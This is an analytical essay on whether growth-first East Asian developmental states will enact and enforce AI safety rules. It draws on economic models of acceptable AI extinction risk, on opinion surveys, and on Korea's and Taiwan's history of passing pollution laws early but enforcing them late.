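# Growth-first developmental states and AI safety constraints

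## What a developmental state is, and what AI safety rules ask of it

A developmental state is a government that makes rapid economic catch-up its first priority and steers private industry to achieve it. The American political scientist Chalmers Johnson introduced the term in 1982 in *MITI and the Japanese Miracle*, a history of Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry. Other scholars soon applied it to South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore. These governments chose which industries to build and pushed firms into them, while their economies grew at rates very few others have matched. Several now pursue an AI industry in a similar way. Meanwhile, lawmakers in many countries have begun to write AI safety constraints, which are binding duties that limit, delay or add cost to building or using AI in order to prevent harm. A state organised around growth has an obvious reason to keep such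 duties light, but it also has an unusual ability to make firms obey them. Most of the evidence on which of these prevails comes from Korea, Taiwan and China.

### Johnson's distinction

Every state intervenes in its economy, as Johnson pointed out, and his list of ordinary reasons included industrial safety, consumer protection and the environment. States differ in which purpose they put first. A regulatory state, for which the United States was his model, sets the rules of competition and lets the market determine which industries exist. It may limit how large a steel company can grow without deciding whether the country needs steel. A developmental state sets a substantive goal, such as having a steel industry, and influences firms until they meet it. Johnson called the two types "market-rational" and "plan-rational", and he distinguished both from the Soviet type, which held to planning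 as a doctrine however bad the results.

Wade (2018), in *Escaping the periphery*, thinks Johnson was wrong about the United States, because its government steers industry too, but he keeps Johnson's distinction between regulatory and developmental states for East Asia. He argues that a developmental state does everything a regulatory state does for the whole economy, such as building roads and schools and regulating markets, and also adopts policies aimed at chosen sectors. *Developmental States*, Haggard's (2018) survey of the literature, stresses the underlying politics of strong states that rest on particular social coalitions. Neither account rules out safety rules in a developmental state, but difficulties start when a rule conflicts with the growth target.

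### How the classic cases worked

The classic period ran through the 1950s and 1960s in Japan and the 1960s and 1970s in Korea and Taiwan. Rulers in those decades based much of their claim to power on growth. Park Chung-hee took power in Korea through a coup in 1961, and the Kuomintang, Taiwan's ruling party, had arrived from the mainland in 1949 after losing a civil war. Neither could point to a free election. Wade describes how both invoked the threat from nearby communist states to justify authoritarian rule, and how both needed living standards to rise enough to contain unrest that an enemy might exploit. Fast industrialisation paid for both the army and higher consumption. To people who reasoned this way, a rule that slowed a factory probably seemed to put national survival at risk.

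A ministry or council, called the pilot agency, led industrial policy. *Institutions for industrial policy* (2026) places an agency like MITI at the core of the East Asian apparatus. In Johnson's account, MITI's officials could choose industries because they controlled foreign exchange and technology imports. They could also cut those industries' costs with cheap credit, tax breaks and protection, and order firms into cartels. Taiwan's Industrial Development Bureau had more direct contact with factories. By the early 1980s it had about 150 staff, mostly engineers, whose contracts required them to visit factories on a set number of days each month.

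Such agencies were partly insulated from ordinary politics. Japan's economic ministries recruited the best graduates by examination, drafted nearly all legislation, and accepted no political appointees below the minister. In Korea and Taiwan, the legislature had little say over economic policy. Wade reports that corruption was routine in parts of both states, though the pilot agencies were largely an exception.

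Officials were distant from politicians, but they stayed close enough to company owners to learn what they needed and win their cooperation, while keeping the power to punish them. The sociologist Peter Evans coined the phrase "embedded autonomy" for this arrangement. Taiwan's government required any industry with more than five firms to form an association. The firms elected its officers, but the government or the Kuomintang appointed its secretary. In Korea, Park arrested leading businessmen soon after the coup and threatened them with jail unless they went to the United States and came back with export orders. State help normally came with performance conditions, such as a deadline for matching the price and quality of imports.

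Workers had no comparable seat. The governments of Korea and Taiwan repressed unions until the late 1980s to hold down wages and free money for investment, and they tightly controlled non-governmental organisations. This matters for safety regulation because unions and campaign groups are among those most likely to demand it and to complain when nobody enforces it.

### How few countries have caught up

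Catch-up growth, meaning fast growth by adopting technology that richer countries already have, has proved harder than it sounds. By Wade's count, fewer than ten non-Western countries have become about as prosperous as Western Europe and North America in the past two hundred years. He also cites a World Bank study which found that, of 101 middle-income countries in 1960, only 13 had reached high income by 2008. His comparison of average incomes with the American average, rounded to the nearest five percentage points, shows how exceptional this success is.

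| Average income as % of the US average | 1970 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 50 | 70 |
| Taiwan | 20 | 80 |
| South Korea | 10 | 70 |
| Malaysia | 15 | 45 |
| China | 5 | 25 |
| Indonesia | 5 | 20 |
| India | 5 | 10 |
| Brazil | 15 | 30 |

Taiwan kept growth at 6 per cent or more for 32 years in a row, from 1962 to 1994, and Korea for 29. China's run became longer than both in 2010, if its statistics are sound.

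Scholars disagree about whether steering caused the growth. In a 1993 report on the East Asian "miracle", the World Bank credited low inflation, education and openness to trade, and judged that interventions in favour of particular industries had generally failed. Haggard notes that the first proponents of the developmental state had set out to challenge this kind of market explanation. Wade sides with them, and adds American aid and privileged access to the American market as causes, but he concedes that there is no conclusive evidence on the effect of the interventions. The dispute matters less for AI safety than one might expect, because officials act on what they believe made their country rich. If they credit early and strong state support for strategic industries, they have a reason to treat AI the same way.

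### Did the developmental state survive?

Korea and Taiwan became democracies from the late 1980s, and their unions gained more legal freedom. In the Asian financial crisis of 1997, Korea ran short of foreign currency, borrowed from the International Monetary Fund and opened its financial system further in return. Many scholars concluded that the model had ended. Iain Pirie, whose work Wade discusses, declared the developmental state dead in 2017. In *Disembedding Autonomy*, the opening chapter of *Asia after the Developmental State*, Carroll and Jarvis observe that writers have explained Asia's rapid transformation largely by its institutions, including centralised planning. The term "developmental state" is therefore of little use to anyone who thinks those institutions have gone.

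Wade concedes to the critics that the state has largely stopped allocating credit, central banks are formally independent, governments have withdrawn from wage bargaining, and most firms no longer need protection to compete. He still calls the developmental state "evolved" rather than "dead", and describes a move from version 1.0 to version 2.0. Governments still choose national technological missions and reorganise their agencies to pursue them, but now at the world frontier instead of behind it. They shift between central direction and looser networks as administrations change.

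Both sides can be right about different features. The Korean state no longer controls credit or openly represses labour, so it has lost much of its old power to coerce. It still chooses strategic industries and keeps close ties to large firms. A Korean ministry in 2026 therefore has less power than Park had to force a company to do anything, including comply with a safety rule, but it has much the same reasons for wanting that company to succeed.

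AI is the best current evidence that the habit survives. Buzna (2026), in *From strategic upgrading to sovereign AI*, argues that "sovereign AI", roughly computing capacity, data and models under national control, now has the role that steel, petrochemicals and semiconductors once had. He points to Korea's presidential AI council and its $22.6 billion package of public investment, loans, tax incentives and risk-sharing, and to Taiwan's plan to spend $3 billion over three years on data centres and computing.

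Korea's model-building programme resembles its earlier industrial policy. In June 2025 the government launched a project to build national foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which other AI products run. *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) reports that the project began with five teams and aimed for at least 95 per cent of the performance of the leading models. Korean planners once set catch-up targets in a similar way, by looking at what Japan had produced ten or twenty years earlier. A second project, due to start in 2027, aims at a frontier model, one at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that the government will put in 4.7 trillion won of equity, with 3.9 trillion for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips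 and 800 billion for training data. Participating companies must match the money. Selection by rounds and matched funding both recognisably derive from the performance condition.

The security motive has also returned. Ha Jung-woo, who became standing vice chairman of the presidential council in August 2026, warned that American export controls on top models could come back at any time (The Korea Times, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*, 2026). He was referring to the controls that Washington placed on Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June. Ha also promised to connect government policy with industry and to speed up decisions, including approvals for data centres. This role is close to that of a pilot agency's head, but a council that connects ministries is much weaker than a ministry that once controlled the country's foreign exchange.

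The parallel has limits. By September 2026 the Korean government was reviewing whether to hold the final evaluation of its foundation model project, and Buzna reports that political disputes and budget delays have slowed Taiwan's AI plans. In *From Labor Scarcity to AI Society*, Draudt-Véjares and Zhuang (2026) find that East Asian governments build on old habits of coordination with business and want AI partly to make up for shrinking workforces. They decline, however, to call this an East Asian model. CSIS's *Export Nation or Ecosystem Power* argues that Korea's export model is no longer enough and that its firms would have to control standards, interfaces and certification systems. If Korean officials accept that advice, they gain a commercial reason to write credible safety rules, because a country that hopes to certify other people's technology needs rules that others trust.

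Korea and Taiwan are rich and want to close a gap in one technology, while Vietnam and India are still trying to close the gap in income. India's average income was only a tenth of the American average in 2010. Vietnam and India both have growth-first governments, a wider term for governments that rank growth above other aims when they conflict, whether or not they have the institutions of a developmental state. India is the clearer case of a government that has this priority but lacks the institutions. Wade compared public infrastructure agencies in Korea and India and found that the Korean one gave its staff several incentives to pursue its goals. The Indian one gave them almost none, and operating staff threatened clients with poor service to extract bribes for normal service.

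### Four kinds of AI safety constraint

AI rules differ greatly in whom they burden, so a government can be strict about one kind and indifferent to another.

*Duties on frontier models* require developers of the most capable general systems to test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. Such duties are rarely binding. In the jurisdictions covered by *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), only four instruments outside the European Union would impose evaluation, risk assessment and incident reporting together, and no legislature had enacted any of them as of August 2026.

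A frontier duty needs a test of which models count, preferably one that works before anybody has released the model. The usual device is a compute threshold: a limit, counted in total arithmetic operations used in training (FLOPs), above which a model carries extra duties. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers can estimate the total in advance with a rule of thumb:

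training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. The factor of six is there because training takes about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold but would be below a threshold of 10²⁶.

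Compute is only a proxy for danger, and it is becoming less reliable because better methods let developers reach the same ability with less training. Compute thresholds are also politically convenient, because whoever sets the number decides whether any domestic company exceeds it. A growth-first government can impose legal duties on frontier developers but set the threshold above the compute its own firms use, so that the law doesn't hold them back until they catch up.

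*Duties on risky uses* depend on what an AI system is for. A bank that uses AI to score loan applicants, or a hospital that uses it in diagnosis, may have to keep records, tell people that AI was involved and have a human check the decisions. These duties apply to far more firms than frontier rules do. They should matter more to a government that counts on AI to raise productivity in every sector than to one that mainly wants a national champion.

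*Labelling* duties require firms to mark AI-generated text, images or sound, or to tell users that they are dealing with a machine. Most firms can comply cheaply, so growth-first governments would probably accept labelling early.

*Control of content* makes providers responsible for what their systems produce. China is the main example. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) reports that China's interim measures on generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023, require providers to register their services, pass security reviews, label generated content and use lawfully sourced data and models. Providers are also responsible for content created on their platforms. The stated targets include disinformation, cyberattacks, discrimination and breaches of privacy. It is debatable whether all of this counts as safety, since the Chinese authorities also treat political dissent as a harm. The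 rules still belong in the comparison because they bind firms and cost them money, and because a state that can police the output of every chatbot could presumably police other aspects of chatbots too.

### Enacting and enforcing

For each of these constraints, we can ask whether the government has enacted it and whether it enforces it. The mapping study gives a first answer about enactment in Asia. Korea, unlike the others, has a broad statute, the AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026. Taiwan relies on binding laws for particular sectors, while Japan, Singapore and India rely on voluntary tools and on evaluations that the government runs or publishes. The study also raises the possibility that countries with larger AI industries regulate them less, but does not settle the question.

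A statute alone is weak evidence of enforcement. Japan passed an AI Promotion Act in 2025 that contains no fines or criminal penalties for private firms, and *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) uses it to distinguish statutory status from coercive enforcement. Japan's law requires little, which is different from an implementation gap, where what is done falls short of what the law requires. A government with a strict law can have a wide gap while one with a weak law has none, yet someone who read only the statutes would think the first government was safer.

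The economist Gunnar Myrdal thought wide gaps between stated policy and practice were typical of what he called the "soft state", which he associated with South Asia and much of the developing world. Soft states enforced rules poorly, with "widespread disobedience by public officials" and collusion between officials and the powerful people they were supposed to regulate. Wade treats Myrdal's opposite, the hard state, as a forerunner of Johnson's idea of the developmental state. But hard states have such gaps too. Wade cites research by Richard Luedde-Neurath, who documented elaborate and often covert controls on trade and investment that the Korean government kept while advertising its liberalisation to the world. This is close to what the political scientist Andrew Walter calls mock compliance. Korean officials could have lifted those controls but chose to keep them. When a capable state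 leaves a safety rule unenforced, the reason is likewise less likely to be a lack of capacity than how its officials weigh growth against the harm the rule would prevent.

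## How income and growth affect the risk a government will take

People often explain weak safety rules in poor countries by calling safety a luxury, something people spend a larger share of their income on as they get richer. If this holds for AI, a growth-first government in a poor country would accept more danger for the same growth than one in a rich country, even if both were well informed and honest. Economists have modeled this trade-off for the most extreme danger, human extinction. They studied how far humanity should develop AI, not what a ministry will do, but their models show how much income ought to matter.

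### Jones's rule

The Stanford economist Charles Jones reduces the problem to one decision: how many years to run a powerful AI. In the simplest model of Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, consumption per person grows at rate g while the AI runs, so T years turn an initial c₀ into c₀e^(gT). Each year also carries a chance δ that the AI ends humanity, which makes the chance of surviving all T years e^(−δT). To keep the arithmetic simple, Jones lets all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, after which any survivors consume the same amount for ever. A planner who counts everyone equally chooses T to maximise

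expected welfare = e^(−δT) × (N/ρ) × u(c₀e^(gT))

N is the population and ρ is the rate at which the planner discounts the future. The function u(c) is the wellbeing, or utility, a person gets from consuming c, with death counted as zero.

One more year of AI costs δ × u(c), a chance δ of losing everything that life is worth. It brings in g × c × u′(c), because consumption rises by g × c and u′(c) is the wellbeing from one more unit of it. N and ρ multiply both sides and cancel. Dividing by u′(c)c gives the rule that running the AI is worthwhile as long as

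δ × v(c) ≤ g, where v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c)c)

The term v(c) is how many years' worth of consumption a person with consumption c would give for a year of life. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States. In a typical American estimate, the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left is worth $10 million, or $250,000 a year, which is about six times the average yearly consumption of about $40,000. If AI raised consumption by 10 per cent a year, Americans should therefore accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 10/6, or 1.67 per cent.

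As people get richer, v rises, and the planner stops once v reaches g/δ. How fast v rises depends on risk aversion, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1 (log utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, so wellbeing has no upper limit. When γ is above 1, wellbeing approaches a ceiling as consumption grows. Jones tried a growth rate of 10 per cent with two values of δ, which he describes as made up.

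| Risk aversion γ | Years of AI if δ = 1% | Consumption afterwards (start = 1) | Total risk of extinction | Years of AI if δ = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 54.6 | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% | 0 |

With log utility and an annual extinction risk from AI (δ) of 1 per cent, the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of ending humanity in exchange for a 55-fold rise in living standards. At 2 per cent, nobody should switch the AI on. A year of life is worth six times annual consumption in the model, so the expected loss is 12 per cent of consumption a year, more than the 10 per cent growth AI would bring. Nobody knows δ to within a factor of two, so the model can't settle whether to build AI. It is more useful for comparing people with different incomes who face the same δ.

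### The same gamble at lower incomes

Jones remarks that people in the poorest countries, and poor people in the United States, would be more willing to gamble with their lives for much higher living standards. His formulas show how much more. If American consumption is 1 and v is 6 there, then v = 6 + ln c with log utility, 7c − 1 when γ is 2, and 6.5c² − 0.5 when γ is 3. The highest acceptable δ is g/v, which for growth of 10 per cent gives these limits:

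| Consumption (US = 1) | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.67% | 1.67% | 1.67% |
| 0.7 | 1.77% | 2.56% | 3.72% |
| 0.5 | 1.88% | 4.00% | 8.89% |
| 0.2 | 2.28% | no sensible answer | no sensible answer |
| 0.1 | 2.70% | no sensible answer | no sensible answer |

Korea's average income was about 0.7 of the American average in 2010 and India's about 0.1, so those rows roughly represent the two countries.

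The gaps appear because v becomes absurdly low. At a fifth of American consumption and a γ of 2, v is 7 × 0.2 − 1 = 0.4, which would mean a person values a year of life at less than half of what they consume in it. Jones, following the economist Sherwin Rosen, points out that v should not fall below 1, since people have to be alive to consume anything. With a γ of 2, v reaches 1 at 29 per cent of American consumption. Judged by average income, China, Indonesia and India were all below that line in 2010, so the formula fails for many of the people the luxury argument is about.

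Economists call a good a luxury if spending on it rises faster than income. In Jones's model, when consumption rises by 1 per cent, the amount a person would pay for a year of life rises by γ + 1/v per cent. At the American level of consumption, this is 1.17 per cent with log utility and 2.17 per cent with a γ of 2. Safety is a luxury in both cases, but much more so when γ is 2.

With log utility, someone with a tenth of American consumption would accept about 1.6 times the risk an American would. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) collects expert estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe that run from zero to almost 100 per cent, so two governments with different beliefs about δ will differ much more than two that differ only in income. With a γ of 2, income matters a great deal, but the model gives no usable number for the poorest countries, where the effect should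 be largest. The claim that a poor country cannot afford AI safety depends on a value of γ and on a curve fitted to Americans, and nobody has checked either at low incomes.

The same arithmetic applies to less drastic rules, because Jones's planner treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies like the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, though he notes that many people would consider the first worse. Suppose an AI safety constraint lowers growth by 0.1 percentage points for a year. At American consumption levels, it is worth having if it prevents at least one death per 6,000 people that year. In a country with a tenth of that consumption, with log utility, it has to prevent at least one per 3,700. Both are demanding standards for a rule that really lowers growth that much. A labelling duty costs almost nothing, so it might be justified in either country even if it rarely saves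 anyone.

### What a fast-growing country has to lose

So far nothing grows unless the AI runs. This is a poor description of a developmental state, and Jones drops the assumption in a second model, where the economy grows at rate g₀ anyway and adopting AI is a single gamble. For an AI that would deliver infinite consumption at once but no medical progress, the highest acceptable chance of extinction is

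δ* = 1/(1 + (γ − 1)v) × 1/(1 + (γ − 1)g₀/r)

Here r is the discount rate adjusted for births and deaths, which Jones sets at 2 per cent. If γ is 2, v is 6 and ordinary growth is 2 per cent, the limit for the United States is 1/7 × 1/2, or 7.1 per cent.

A country with half of American consumption has a v of 2.5. If it also grows at 2 per cent, its limit is 14.3 per cent, double the American limit. If it grows at 6 per cent, a rate that Taiwan matched or exceeded for 32 years, the limit is 1/3.5 × 1/4, or 7.1 per cent again. Here faster growth cancels the whole effect of lower income, because a country that is getting rich has more to lose.

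The formula exaggerates this because it assumes that 6 per cent growth continues for ever, whereas catch-up growth slows as the gap closes. Still, it distinguishes two kinds of country that the luxury argument treats alike: stagnant poor countries, which have the strongest reason to gamble, and successful developmental states, which have a safer way to get rich. To gamble, officials in a successful developmental state would have to believe that the old growth is ending, as those in Korea and Taiwan may well do given their shrinking workforces.

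### Stricter limits, and an exception

Growiec and Prettner reach much lower limits on acceptable extinction risk than Jones. They consider an AI that takes over the world's important decisions and either serves human welfare or causes extinction immediately. With a discount rate of 3 per cent, growth of 30 per cent after the takeover and risk aversion of 1.5, their planner accepts an extinction risk of at most 0.28 per cent. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety.

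Most of this strictness comes from how they value life. They measure consumption in multiples of what a person needs to survive, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. A year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, against Jones's six. If the value is set to six and everything else is unchanged, their equations give a limit of about 16 per cent. Many of the risk estimates they collect are higher than that, so there is still reason to take the danger seriously, but a government that wants to go ahead could accept much more risk. I would not use the 0.28 per cent figure to judge any country's policy.

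Jones finds an important exception for AI that saves lives. In one scenario, AI raises growth to 10 per cent and cuts yearly mortality from 1 to 0.5 per cent, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years. The acceptable one-off risk of extinction then rises from 4.9 to 29 per cent with a γ of 2, and from 1.9 to 26.5 per cent with a γ of 3. Extra consumption is worth less to people the more they already have, but extra years of life directly offset the risk of death.

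A health ministry could cite this result in favour of fast adoption, especially where many people die young, but existing medicines could prevent many of those deaths, and ordinary catch-up growth would help pay for them. The exception also applies only if the same system brings both the cures and the danger. A hospital's diagnostic tool may save lives without risking extinction, so its benefits do not justify weak rules for frontier models.

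### Can growth itself bring safety?

A growth-first government has another reply, which is that countries become careful once they are rich, so the quickest way to safety is to grow. Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, gives this argument a formal basis. The yearly chance of catastrophe in his model is

δ = k × C^ε × H^(−β)

C is total consumption, H is the total output of safety goods, and k is a constant. ε measures how strongly consumption raises the risk, and β measures how strongly safety goods lower it. When ε is somewhat larger than β, a growing economy becomes more dangerous if the share of its resources devoted to safety stays fixed. But v rises with income, so people gradually move workers and scientists from consumption into safety. The risk climbs, levels off and then falls towards zero. Aschenbrenner calls the dangerous stretch the "time of perils", a term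 from the astronomer Carl Sagan.

Humanity's chance of survival depends on the total risk over time. Faster growth makes the early years more dangerous but makes the risk fall sooner. Aschenbrenner simulated this by raising population growth, which speeds up invention in his model, from 1 to 2 per cent for 30 years. The long-run chance of survival rose from 19.3 to 20.8 per cent. Stopping growth altogether would keep the risk high until a catastrophe occurred.

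The result holds only if γ is above 1, ε is not far above β, and society divides its resources between consumption and safety in the best way, given how impatient people are. Aschenbrenner doubts that real countries do this, because the whole world shares the benefit of preventing a catastrophe, and he warns against reading his curve as a prediction about any particular country. The timescale is an even bigger problem for AI policy, because his curve takes centuries to turn and AI capabilities are changing within years. For hundreds of years, an observer would see only that faster growth had increased the risk. A ministry that uses this argument to postpone safety rules would have to show that its extra wealth will fund safety work before the dangerous systems arrive.

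Some evidence suggests that rich countries shift towards safety. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, points to health's growing share of research and of total spending, and to a sharp rise since 1970 in the cost of complying with major health, safety and environmental regulations. Rising demand for clean air in industrialising countries fits this pattern. But these are correlations, and they concern harms that people can see around them, so they are weak evidence about whether richer voters will pay to prevent a disaster that has never happened.

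### What surveys find

At first sight, opinion surveys suggest that poorer people are more willing to gamble on AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of AI statistics, includes an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries from March and April 2025. North Americans and Europeans were generally less excited and more nervous about AI products, while excitement was highest in China and Indonesia. In Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore, more than 80 per cent of respondents expected AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years.

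However, Singapore is far richer than the other three, and the link with income disappears when people are asked a more direct question. In a 21-country survey for Google, Ipsos (2026) made respondents choose between advancing science, medicine and other fields through AI and protecting affected industries through regulation. The table shows their answers alongside the share who trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly in the 2025 survey.

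| Country | Prefer advances through AI | Trust own government to regulate AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 71% | no figure |
| South Korea | 70% | 46% |
| Japan | 67% | 32% |
| Brazil | 62% | 48% |
| Singapore | 53% | 81% |
| United States | 53% | 31% |
| South Africa | 47% | 55% |
| India | 46% | 65% |

Nigeria and India are both poor, yet they are at opposite ends of the list. Koreans and Japanese are much richer than people in either country and were almost as keen on AI as Nigerians. Nervousness also rose more in India over one year than in any other country in the 2025 survey, by 14 percentage points, too quickly for average income to be the cause.

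These surveys are a weak test of Jones's model. The Google survey asked people to choose between scientific and medical progress and protecting industries, which sounds more like saving jobs than preventing accidents. Someone could choose progress and still want strict testing of frontier models. Survey results also vary with wording and method. In the same year, 31 per cent of Americans told Ipsos they trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, while 44 per cent told Pew they trusted it to do so effectively. New Space Economy's *New Poll* summarises the results of Pew's 25-country survey as more cautious than excited, but 59 per cent of Ipsos's respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks.

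The samples are also a problem, especially in poor countries. Stanford HAI describes an online survey of 48,340 people by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, in which more than 80 per cent of employees in India, China and Nigeria said they regularly used AI at work. The Nigerian respondents were disproportionately urban and educated. Data on whole populations show the opposite, with more AI use in richer countries. The Melbourne researchers found that the differences between countries remained after they controlled for age and education, but those controls cannot account for people who are not online. Ipsos's samples are probably skewed in a similar way. In 20 of the 21 countries in its Google survey, over half of respondents had used an AI application in the past year, which seems too high for the general population of the poorest countries.

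The surveys give some evidence that people in fast-growing parts of Asia are hopeful about AI, but almost none that poverty makes people accept its dangers. Hope may be more closely tied to recent experience of growth, or to trust in government, than to income. High trust could also make it easier for officials to leave a rule unenforced, because fewer people would think to check.

### Why governments depart from the planner

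Jones's planner gives everyone alive the same weight and discounts the future only slowly, but real governments have shorter horizons. Impatience alone changes nothing in his first model, where ρ cancels, but it matters when the growth comes first and the harm later. Growiec and Prettner calculate how far away an extinction that is certain to happen would have to be for the planner to accept it, again with growth of 30 per cent and risk aversion of 1.5. It would have to be 613 years away at a discount rate of 1 per cent, 196 years at 3 per cent and 118 years at 5 per cent. A politician's horizon is shorter than any of these. A South Korean president serves a single five-year term, during which investment figures come out every quarter and a disaster with a 1 per cent chance each year has a 95 per cent chance of not happening.

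Rulers who justify their power by growth also gain legitimacy from it, which the planner ignores. Park Chung-hee needed rising incomes to make up for the lack of an election. If such a ruler gives growth twice the planner's weight, the rule becomes δ × v ≤ 2g, and the acceptable risk at American consumption doubles to 3.33 per cent. That is higher than the 2.70 per cent that log utility gives for a country with a tenth of that consumption, so political incentives can raise the acceptable risk more than poverty does. They can also lower it, because a government that claims to deliver results will suffer if people blame it for a visible disaster.

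The risk a government will take also depends on who decides. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and company heads to decide whether to deploy the most powerful AI, and suspect that these people are unusually willing to take risks. A developmental state makes such concentrated control more likely because it deliberately shields its pilot agency from the legislature and the public. Even if citizens became more cautious as they grew richer, their caution might not influence the officials who set the rules.

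Finally, governments fear falling behind. The planner can stop AI everywhere, but a single country that stops gives up its own growth and removes only its own share of the danger. If that share were a tenth, a country with a v of 6 would keep going until the total yearly risk reached 16.7 per cent instead of 1.67 per cent, even if it counted the harm to people abroad. This reasoning is strongest for frontier models, whose dangers cross borders. It is much weaker for a faulty loan model or diagnostic tool, because the victims live mostly in the country that uses it, and their own government can protect them whatever other countries do.

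## Safety and pollution laws in Korea and Taiwan: enacted early, enforced late

Korea and Taiwan put economic growth ahead of controlling pollution, a danger that Korean officials, at least, expected from the start. Both governments passed pollution laws while their countries were still fairly poor, barely enforced them for a decade or more, and began to tighten enforcement seriously only in the late 1980s. If they treat AI the same way, the year a safety law passes will be a poor guide to when firms have to obey it.

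### Korea's law without inspectors

Korea enacted its Pollution Prevention Act in November 1963, in the second year of its first five-year plan. *韓国における環境技術開発の変容* (Bae 裵, 2013), a history of Korean environmental technology, says the government expected industrialisation to cause pollution. It also repeats a report that the government copied the act directly from an Osaka ordinance on factories, which would fit the government's habit of setting industrial targets by looking at Japan.

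The act was fairly strong on paper. *The Korean Model of Development and its Environmental Implications* (You) notes that it let the government set limits on emissions and required pollution-control equipment in all new factories. But nobody enforced it for four years. *Historical Changes of Korean Environmental Policy and Their Implications* (Heo, 1997) says the health ministry had no implementing decree until 1967, when it also assigned five officials to the task. The first funding came in 1970. Even then there was no systematic monitoring, and polluters were rarely penalized. *The Korean Model of Development* describes the health ministry as the least powerful in the government and says that officials saw pollution victims who protested as enemies of economic growth.

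More staff would not have helped much without political backing. In January 1971 the government amended the act to require permits for polluting facilities and to let the health minister order factories to move. That August, a health official brought a draft enforcement decree, the executive order that turns a statute into detailed rules, to a meeting of economic ministers. Kim Hak-ryeol, who ran the Economic Planning Board, Korea's pilot agency, called him an idiot. According to Moon's *Environmental Policy and Green Government in Korea*, Kim agreed that the environment was important but said that any money for it could build another factory. He said they could think about it again in ten years and "it won't be too late then".

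The government may have passed the 1963 law because it threatened few firms, let ministers say they had dealt with the problem, and gave them powers they could use later. That is a guess, but there is better evidence for the late 1970s. Heo finds that the government wanted its reforms in that period to be largely symbolic and to calm public fear.

By then the fear was justified. Average sulphur dioxide in Seoul's air rose from 36 parts per billion in 1969 to 94 in 1980. Korea later set a standard of 50, while the United States and Japan used 30. In 1977 a farming family in Damyang became paralysed, and doctors found large amounts of mercury in their rice. Parliament passed the Environmental Conservation Act that December. The act introduced environmental quality targets, regular monitoring and impact assessments for projects. However, other ministries opposed the decree on impact assessment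 and delayed it until the early 1980s. Moon puts environmental spending in 1978 at 0.071 per cent of the government budget.

In May 1979 hundreds of women at a factory in Ulsan needed treatment after drinking water with 94 times the permitted level of chromium. Six days later President Park told his prime minister to speed up the creation of an environmental agency. The Environmental Administration opened in January 1980, but it remained under the health ministry and gained few responsibilities beyond those of the ministry's existing pollution bureau.

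In the late 1970s, firms left some of the cheap government loans for pollution equipment unused. They didn't believe the state could make everyone install the equipment, and a firm that complied alone would have borne a cost its competitors avoided. A researcher at the Korean Chamber of Commerce later told Moon that businesses had not worried much about environmental policy in the 1980s because they knew the government would not sacrifice the economy for it. When the agency tried to strengthen its charge on emissions, business associations objected and the agency gave up. Firms usually complain about a costly rule they expect to have to obey, so industry's silence about a safety rule can be a sign that firms don't expect it to be enforced.

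### Taiwan's choice of targets

Taiwan passed a Water Pollution Control Act in 1974 and an Air Pollution Control Act in 1975. *The Environmental Laws and Policies of Taiwan* (Tang, 1994) describes them as primitive compared with the American laws they imitated. Air quality standards had no legal force until 1992. Discharge limits applied to a pollutant's concentration, not its total amount, so until 1991 a factory could comply by diluting its waste. Inspectors could fine a persistent offender every day, but the maximum fine could be less than the firm saved by polluting.

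Taiwan's Industrial Development Bureau visited factories routinely, but the state had few pollution inspectors. Even in 1991, four years after it set up a national environmental agency, it had 691 inspectors for 95,327 registered factories, or one for every 138. The same inspectors were also responsible for 12.6 million vehicles. The authorities collected about a quarter of the fines they imposed in 1990 and 56 per cent of those they imposed in 1991.

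With so few inspectors, the government enforced selectively. It began with state enterprises, which were large polluters with money for equipment. The government could also instruct them directly. By August 1989, 63 of the 72 state enterprises in its water programme had made the required improvements, against 53 of 72 large private firms. Its easiest success was with fuel. The state oil company had a monopoly, so a single decision could cut the sulphur in fuel sold across the island. The limit fell to 2 per cent in 1986 and 1.5 per cent in 1990. Small scrap dealers were much harder to control. They burned old cables for the metal, at night if necessary, and many could not afford to move to the industrial districts the government had set aside for them. The government eventually targeted their supply by banning imports of waste cable from 1993.

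### Residents at the factory gate

Many Taiwanese did not wait for the inspectors. From the early 1980s, people living near polluting plants surrounded them, blocked the gates and demanded money or closure. They called this "self-relief". Terao (2002), in *An Institutional Analysis of Environmental Pollution Disputes in Taiwan*, reproduces a count of protests by the researcher Wu Chieh-min:

| Protests in Taiwan | 1983 | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 |
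|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About the environment | 37 | 62 | 39 | 98 | 146 | 200 |
| About any subject | 173 | 204 | 274 | 337 | 734 | 1,172 |

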